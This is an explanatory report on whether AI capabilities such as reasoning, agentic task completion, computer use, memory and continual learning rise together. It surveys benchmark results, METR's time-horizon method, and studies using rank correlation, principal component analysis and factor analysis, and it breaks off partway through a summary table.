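# Do AI capabilities advance together? Correlation and transfer between reasoning, agentic work, computer use, memory and continual learning

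## Five capabilities, how each is measured, and two questions about them

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a computer program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. People use these systems for work as different as proving theorems and filling in web forms. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and group the benchmarks by capability dimension, the kind of thing a system can do. Five dimensions matter most for systems that work with little supervision: reasoning, agentic task completion (carrying a job through many steps with tools), computer use (operating software through its screen), memory, and continual learning (improving through experience after deployment without losing older abilities).

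New models usually improve on several of these capabilities at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model released in September 2026 and compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 37.3% to 57.9% on software jobs in a command-line terminal, from 65.7% to 72.6% on long office tasks at a desktop, and from 73.8% to 96.3% on recalling details from very long conversations. The announcement has no heading for continual learning.

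Models of this generation still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly, but when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on all four runs, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%; *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed prompt that at least one of five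 recent models had failed at least once in four attempts. Because the exam is built from known weak spots, its scores don't show how often an ordinary user would run into one.

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", a term that suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do (Bhatia, 2026, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*). If one underlying ability raises all the scores, it is odd that such gaps remain, but if the abilities are separate, it is odd that they rise together.

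### Correlation and transfer

People often confuse two questions about whether capabilities advance together. The first is about correlation, or whether models that score higher on one capability tend to score higher on another. A table of scores can answer this without identifying the cause. The second is about transfer, or whether training on one capability changes another. For example, training a model further on mathematics alone might make it better at operating a spreadsheet, or it might make it worse, which is called negative transfer. A table of scores can't answer this, because finished models differ from each other in too many ways. The clean test is to take two copies of one model, train one of them further on mathematics, and compare how well the two operate a spreadsheet.

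Correlation and transfer can each occur without the other. Suppose that before every release, a company buys new mathematics problems and new recordings of people using a mouse and keyboard to train its model, and neither dataset improves the other skill. Each release still beats the last on tests of both mathematics and computer use, so the scores are close to perfectly correlated across releases even though there is no transfer.

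For the opposite case, imagine two companies that each have 100 units of training to use. Each unit of coding training adds one point to a model's coding score. Each unit of mathematics training adds one point to its mathematics score and, through transfer, half a point to its coding score. The first company uses 80 units on mathematics and 20 on coding, so its model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding. The second uses 20 on mathematics and 80 on coding, so its model scores 20 and 90. The model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, even though 40 of its 60 coding points came from mathematics training.

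There is little doubt that capabilities are correlated in real models. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes benchmark scores as highly correlated even across nominally different domains, and offers two possible explanations. Developers may work hard on every domain before each release, for instance by buying training data for each one, in which case the correlation has no deeper explanation. Or there may be a factor of general capability, something like IQ in humans. If developers neglect a domain, models should stay behind in it under the first explanation but improve anyway under the second.

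### How developers build a system

Most of the evidence on transfer depends on knowing which part of a system somebody changed. There are four steps to keep apart.

During pretraining, a model reads an enormous body of text and learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When it guesses wrong, training slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Bhatia illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The training text uses only 17 symbols: the fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop for a solved board. Each "sentence" lists the starting board in its first sixteen symbols and then names the tile that moves at each step. From the seventeenth symbol on, guessing the next symbol means choosing a move. A model that guesses well enough on any scrambled board has arguably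 learned to solve the puzzle without being given the rules.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model further by having it imitate example answers. It is a direct way to teach the form of a task, such as how to reply to a question or write a command that other software will accept.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the rewarded ones. Rewards are easiest to assign when a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests. Epoch AI lists as an open question how far the gains spread to work that is harder to check.

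The **scaffold** is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory files and a loop in which to act. Changing it can move scores a good deal even though the model's weights stay the same. R&D World (2026) compiled developers' own figures for several models, with and without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.4% to 52.2% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%. Tools can also close gaps between models. Claude Mythos Preview trailed Claude Mythos 5 without tools (56.8% to 59.0%) but scored about the same with them (64.7% to 64.5%).

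### Reasoning

Reasoning means inferring an answer step by step when recall alone isn't enough. The main technical requirement is a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens allows it to do more computation and build on intermediate results. It can also detect mistakes and go back to correct them. Developers now offer settings for how much reasoning a model does, and a score means little without the setting. OpenAI's tables report the highest score achieved at any effort setting.

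For several years a standard test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions scored by the share of correct answers. Epoch AI now regards it as clearly saturated. The six models in OpenAI's comparison all fall between 92.6% and 96.0% on its hardest subset, which leaves almost no room to tell a better reasoner from a slightly luckier one. (This is also a nuisance for anyone computing correlations, since a test on which every model scores the same can't correlate with anything.)

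Models still get clearly different scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions testing expert knowledge. But even within reasoning, the choice of test can change which model looks stronger. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% to 87.8%, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 57.2% to 65.0%. This may be partly because Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects and rewards knowledge as well as reasoning.

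Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual items than on text and symbols. This makes sense, because if a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, more reasoning from the wrong count won't help. Epoch AI also judges that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning on text alone, though it admits that this is hard to state precisely.

### Agentic task completion and the time horizon

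An agentic task can't be finished in a single reply. The system has to act, observe the result, and use it to choose the next action. The basic mechanism is the tool call, in which the model writes a command in an agreed format and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message saying the task is done.

Agentic work requires recovering from errors and knowing when the work is finished, which are separate from getting any single step right and which a one-shot question doesn't test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by two models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, an early reasoning model. But o1 gave up too early or handed in work without checking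 it in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues caution that o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the second comparison may reflect the tasks more than the model.

Terminal-Bench is a widely used test of this kind. The system gets a command line and a software job, and it succeeds if the finished result passes automatic tests. Snorkel AI, a company that publishes leaderboards, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each resolved 65.8% of the tasks in version 4.1.

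A percentage like that depends on how hard the tasks are. The time horizon is meant to avoid this problem by expressing difficulty in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR introduced it in the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

First, researchers time people doing the tasks. The original collection had 170 tasks: 66 single-step software decisions that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

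The AI system then attempts every task several times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, with continuous scores converted using a threshold set at human performance.

Last, a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, relates success to task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t is how long the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. Fitting finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the system's record. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

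Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a $\beta$ close to 1 (with natural logarithms), which gives the model roughly a one in five chance on a four-hour task and one in nine on an eight-hour task. Its chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 59 minutes. The method borrows from item response theory, a family of models that predict a score from the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. These models usually infer difficulty from the test-takers' results, but METR bases it on how long the task takes humans.

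The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it isn't how long a system can work alone, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The time a task takes people explains a lot of what makes it hard for a model, but much of the difficulty depends on other factors.

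The people METR timed were skilled but new to the material. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, with points for features such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can be very different. The strongest systems are also exceeding the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

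### Computer use

Computer use means working through the graphical interface that people use. The system receives a screenshot and sends back clicks, keystrokes and drags. Unlike a terminal agent, it must turn "the Submit button" into a position on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this ability almost in isolation. The model is given a screenshot from professional software and told which item to find, and its answer is correct if the point it chooses lands on that item. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%.

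OSWorld tests whether a system can complete a whole computer task, beyond finding the right button. The system gets a real desktop with working applications and an instruction in plain language, and a program checks the state of the machine at the end. The established version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, and humans score 72.4% according to gentic.news. Models have passed that score, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

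Those tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced them with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The desktop comes with files, old messages and account records that belong to one consistent fictional user. It also has 31 imitation web services, including email, banking and team chat. In some tasks, a new message halfway through changes the user's request. In others, the agent should stop and ask a question, which a simulated user with limited knowledge answers.

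Scoring is more elaborate than before, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, all applied to the final state so that the system may take any valid route. Binary accuracy, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it, counts a task only when its final score is 1, while partial accuracy averages the fine-grained scores over all tasks. In the June 2026 results, the best configuration had a partial accuracy of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial accuracy, at 49.5% to 48.9%, but Opus finished 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Anyone correlating computer use with another capability will therefore rank these two models differently depending on which measure they use.

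The scaffold matters here too. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of tasks when it sent one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several at once, though its partial credit barely changed. Later scores are much higher, but they come from different set-ups. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial-credit score on a subset of tasks that run without internet access. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict, and notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so the two models' scores shouldn't be ranked together.

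### Memory

Memory is the ability to store information and retrieve it when a task requires it, whether minutes or weeks later. Current systems can store information in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at once, and in notes or files outside the model, which the scaffold saves and the model can look up.

MRCR is a common test of the context window. It places several nearly identical requests and their replies in a very long conversation, and the model must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the third of eight. This gets harder as the conversation gets longer. With eight such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on conversations of up to a million, even though the text still fit in the window. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less, from 100.0% to 96.3%.

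A long enough job will exceed any context window. The usual remedy has been compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each round can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. A system can therefore gain substantial practical memory from its scaffold alone, which a test like MRCR would not measure.

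MRCR also doesn't test the harder part of remembering, which is updating what you remember as things change. Retrieving the third of eight poems only requires finding text that stays the same. An agent halfway through a purchase order has to keep track of which of thirty items it has dealt with and which price an email has since corrected. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents were weakest on this kind of hidden or changing information.

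### Continual learning

Continual learning requires more than memory, because a system with perfect memory could still make the same mistake every day. The system has to perform better with experience, and keep both that improvement and its older abilities.

The obvious way to do this is to keep updating the weights, but that can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new. This happens because the same weights serve many skills. Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. Sutton and Javed also argue that updating is necessary because the world is vastly more complex than any agent, and every approximation of it needs constant revision.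 Their confidence is unsurprising, since they have founded a company to build agents on this principle, and Sutton's remark does not demonstrate that forgetting can be cured.

The other way leaves the weights unchanged. The system writes down what it has learned and reads the notes before its next attempt. Epoch AI observes that when AI systems improve through repeated attempts, they typically do it this way. Catastrophic forgetting can't occur when the weights are fixed, but everything learned has to fit into text that the model can find and use again, and it is not clear that every skill can be written down.

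EBR-bench tests for learning of this kind by having an AI system repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game (Epoch AI, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). Its topline score is the best result in the last two playthroughs of a run. A model that plays well from the start will also score well, so learning has to be judged by the change from early games to late ones. Models showed little or no improvement when the benchmark appeared in July 2026, but Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since reported substantial improvement in three newer models. EBR-bench covers only half of the definition, because it doesn't check whether the model got worse at anything else.

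### One task, several capabilities

Each of the larger benchmarks measures more than one capability. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. Reading a PDF of instructions and operating an old-fashioned reimbursement portal require computer use in the narrow sense. Working out the right amount from messy receipts and matching them against emails and bank charges requires reasoning. The form also requires an employee detail that appears only in an earlier report, so the agent has to find it and keep track of it, along with everything else, until the form is complete. The agent must change its plan when a new email arrives during the task, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

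*OSWORLD 2.0* labels 42.6% of its tasks as needing reasoning across several sources, 41.7% as needing visual or spatial precision, and 39.8% as needing the agent to keep track of many items. Agents failed because they dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. The paper seldom attributes failures to basic control of the screen, so a developer could raise this "computer use" score considerably without improving that control.

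Models can also work without clicking. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to other software, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on that kind of work and about 37% on the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* presents a scaffold that explicitly allows this approach by adding shell commands to the usual mouse and keyboard actions. When a model works this way, its computer-use score partly measures coding ability.

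A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to what it tests. OpenAI and Snorkel AI both classify Agents' Last Exam as a computer-use benchmark, but *OSWORLD 2.0* counts only 34% of the exam's public tasks as relying mainly on graphical software. OpenAI's tables list ARC-AGI-3 under abstract reasoning, but it puts the system in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praised GPT-6 Astra for how efficiently it learns to handle these environments. That is close to continual learning, at least within one game.

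This overlap makes correlations between benchmarks harder to interpret. Scores on two benchmarks can rise together because both test much of the same skill, so a high correlation between "reasoning" and "computer use" may partly reflect the reasoning that computer-use tasks require. Combining several skills in one score can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar partial-credit scores overall, but GPT-5.5 led by 51.2% to 43.9% on the 45 tasks that need visual or spatial precision. Opus led by 52.0% to 43.1% on the tasks that depend on knowing when to ask the user, though there were only six of those.

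## Correlations between benchmark scores across many models

Researchers test whether capabilities rise together by checking whether the models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others. Samples range from a handful of models to more than 4,000. Nearly every study of general benchmarks finds strong positive correlations and one dominant factor, but the studies disagree about how many factors there are. Some find only one that is distinguishable from chance, while others find three or eight.

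### Rank correlation

Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a computer-use test. On mathematics they finish in the order A, B, C, D, E, and on computer use in the order B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. For each model, take the difference $d$ between its two ranks and square it. Four models moved by one place here, so the squares add up to 4. For $n$ models the correlation is

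$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Epoch AI prefers ranks because benchmark progress isn't linear. When a test is nearly saturated, a large improvement on other tests may correspond to a gain of only a point or two.

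Epoch AI computed the correlation between scores for every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. After it sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. So a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The methods note swaps the 0.79 and 0.68, and counts 15 benchmarks where the main text has 17. The main text's order is almost certainly right, since it also describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them.

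Some of these pairs have only five models in common, and randomly ordering five models would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, but it depends on which models developers and evaluators chose to test. A benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will also correlate with almost any other that covers the same years.

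### Principal component analysis

Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, which are too many to compare one by one, but principal component analysis (PCA) can summarize their correlations. The usual first step is to rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 across models. PCA then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier components.

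The first component's share of the variance follows closely from the correlations. Suppose $n$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$. No test stands out, so they all get the same weight. PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the variance of the weighted sum is then $1+(n-1)r$. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so the total is $n$, and the first component's share is

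$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

If $n$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first principal component explains $(1 + (n - 1)r)/n$ of the variance in standardized scores. For ten tests at $r = 0.73$, that is 7.57/10, or about 76%, and the other nine components explain 2.7% each. A first component of 76% therefore mostly restates an average correlation of 0.73 and shouldn't count as extra evidence. The share also depends on the number of tests. At the same correlation, it is 86.5% for two tests and only slightly more than 73% for a very long list. When the correlations are unequal, the first component's share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

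Even unrelated tests have a first component, so researchers need a rule for which components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any component that explains more variance than a single test contributes. Parallel analysis is stricter. It runs the same PCA on many random datasets of the same shape and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in nearly all of those datasets.

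*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports a PCA of three safety scores and two general capability tests. The first component explains 48.7% of the variance. When the auditors shuffled each column to destroy any real relationship, the first component still typically explained about 34%, and the cut-off for beating chance was about 44%. A version based on ranks gave 40.8%, so parallel analysis retained no components. The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22, so not every collection of AI benchmarks produces correlations as high as Epoch AI's.

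### Factor analysis

PCA summarises all the variance in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis models only what the tests share. In its simplest version, the standardised score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's position on the common factor, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on that factor. The term $u_{ij}$ contains everything specific to the test, including special skills, luck and mistakes in the answer key. If these specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the ten-test example every loading is $\sqrt{0.73}$, about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 73% of the variance. PCA's 76% is higher because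 its component also includes some of the test-specific variance.

The choice of method can matter a good deal. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that PCA ignores measurement error and so overfits to the benchmarks used. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran PCA and factor analysis on the same 60 models and 44 tasks. The results were similar for the strongest dimension but much less so for the rest, and the two methods' rankings of the models along matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. Maimon and colleagues prefer factor analysis, partly because the average of their factor scores correlated at 0.73 with human preference ratings of 13 models, against 0.28 for PCA. However, a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86, better than either method, so this comparison is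 a weak argument for their factors.

Neither method shows what causes the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence between "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, and "psychological *g*", a single capacity that produces that pattern. Factor analysis can establish only psychometric *g*.

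### From three factors to one

Early evidence pointed to several underlying abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly variants of GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, but they had expected this from so small a sample.

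Finding three factors is compatible with a strong general factor. The reasoning factor correlated with comprehension at 0.51, and comprehension with language modelling at 0.43. Because the average correlation across the 27 tasks was 0.56, the first component in a PCA of the same table would also explain at least 58% of the variance. The three-factor result looks different largely because of rotation. Once the number of factors is fixed, analysts can rotate the axes without changing how well the factors reproduce the correlations. They usually rotate them until each test loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name but also divides what all the tests have in common among them.

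The next year, Ilić and Gignac (2024) published a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. All the correlations among the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73. They had predicted a general factor above four narrower ones (fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge), but that statistical model failed to give a usable solution. A single factor didn't fit well either. They accepted a version with a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

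The 12 tests covered a fairly narrow range. Nine came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the three specialist-knowledge scores correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 involved using tools or operating software.

More recent tables use harder benchmarks and show much the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

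The same researchers then gave ten models tests adapted from clinical psychology, and the results fit the pattern less neatly. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle about which shape completes a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. The second figure is very imprecise because it comes from only ten models. Still, it is consistent with the weakness in visual reasoning that Kelly and colleagues found with their elementary prompts, and it suggests that the single factor appears partly because the usual tables include few visual tests.

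### Comparison with human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation between people's scores is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac found higher figures for language models, with an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

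Part of the gap comes from measurement error. Random error in a test pulls its correlations towards zero, and people's scores vary with tiredness, mood and luck. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and the median for their language-model tests at 0.97. The correction raises the human correlations to between 0.56 and 0.67, and the models' correlation to about 0.75. The difference in reliability therefore seems to explain around half of the gap. Consistent with this, the average correlation among the six shortest language-model tests, which have 52 questions or fewer, was 0.63.

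The choice of tests explains some of the rest, because these 12 tests were all text, while good human test batteries include spatial puzzles. But even the purely verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

The populations of models and people also differ in ways that correcting for reliability can't fix. A leaderboard mixes tiny models with ones hundreds of times larger, and the larger ones score higher on nearly everything. Krakauer adds that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and train them all on overlapping text, so models aren't independent draws from a population, whereas people roughly are. The higher correlation is therefore poor evidence that language models have a more unified intelligence than people do.

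### Agentic work and computer use

Most of these tables cover question-and-answer tests, so they can't show whether reasoning scores correlate with agentic ones. The best evidence on that comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Four of the snapshot's 12 benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or work with tools, including Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line jobs, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions.

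Zhu kept the 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and a visual check all supported keeping one factor. The four work-related benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. If agentic skill were largely separate from reasoning, these four should have formed their own cluster.

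This result has two limits. The 96 entries cover fewer than 96 models, because one model can appear several times at different reasoning settings. The table also has no test of computer use in the narrow sense. It has no vision test either, because Zhu left out the only one to avoid losing about a third of the entries.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) covers capabilities closer to the ones in this report. It pools results from 30 agent benchmarks in five groups: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces, and function calling (choosing the right software tool and calling it correctly). The function-calling benchmarks are largely saturated, programming has improved fastest, and enterprise workflows remain the hardest. But when the paper derives overall capability scores from the pooled results, the resulting ranking correlates at 0.84 with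 Epoch AI's overall ranking, which the paper describes as based mainly on coding and mathematics.

Scores can rise at different speeds while the models stay in the same order, so the groups can be correlated even if progress is uneven. But the 0.84 isn't decisive, since many of the pooled benchmarks test programming or mathematics. The data are also noisier than Zhu's, because Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same set-up, whereas Krsteski and colleagues combine results from 221 scaffolds. Ten of the 30 benchmarks have results for only five agents. A fair test of whether the groups are correlated would run the same models with one scaffold on all five groups. *Messier* did this for only six of the benchmarks, with five models.

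### What remains after the first dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that the first component leaves unexplained in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and similar in size. Among the most important benchmarks, they range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA.

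The second component is smaller, and in parallel analysis it is borderline whether it exceeds what chance would produce. Its largest positive weights are on agentic and computer-use tests: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and a set of tasks in the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). The negative weights are on two visual tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest.

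The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. The author thinks Anthropic intended this, since the company had concentrated on agentic coding, and treats it as slight evidence that developers' choices drive the pattern of scores. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and the same companies' current models may differ less. The component shows that two developers' models could be at a similar general level and still have consistently different strengths, one in computer use and the other in advanced mathematics.

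Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five tests. Seven of the ten correlations between tests were then negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows arithmetically from removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights in it, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. That alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had been hiding.

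Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), and so did school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53). These pairings suggest a split between hard reasoning and routine execution. The split may not be stable, because the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the following six months.

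*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough search for structure beneath the general factor. It analysed more than 4,000 models' results on individual questions, rather than their total scores, from six benchmarks on a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. It used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify possible structures in advance and check how well each one reproduces the data. The study compared six structures, including a single general factor, six unrelated factors, and a "bifactor" structure in which every question depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark.

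Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure as the best compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity. It predicted held-out answers somewhat better than the general factor alone. But when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Belonging to the same benchmark therefore explains only part of what questions have in common beyond general ability.

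Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks made up 43%. The contributor, whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture (4%) and how its developers tuned it for use (2%) combined. Difficulty affects every model on a benchmark equally and can't change their order. Excluding it, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance. They warn against treating this as the effect of a person or a company, because it combines the effects of training data, computing power, tuning methods and even poor documentation. Still, much of the difference between models on a leaderboard evidently comes from how particular groups build them.

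Instruction tuning also seems to improve some abilities and worsen others. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models with a chat format, which have usually been trained to follow instructions, scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction following and lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Three years earlier, Burnell and colleagues had found that instruction tuning correlated with reasoning at 0.44 and with language modelling at −0.50. Both findings are consistent with negative transfer but can't establish it, because the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways.

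### Why the studies disagree on the number of factors

| Study | Models and tests | How the researchers chose the number | Result | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 factors | 33%, after rotation |
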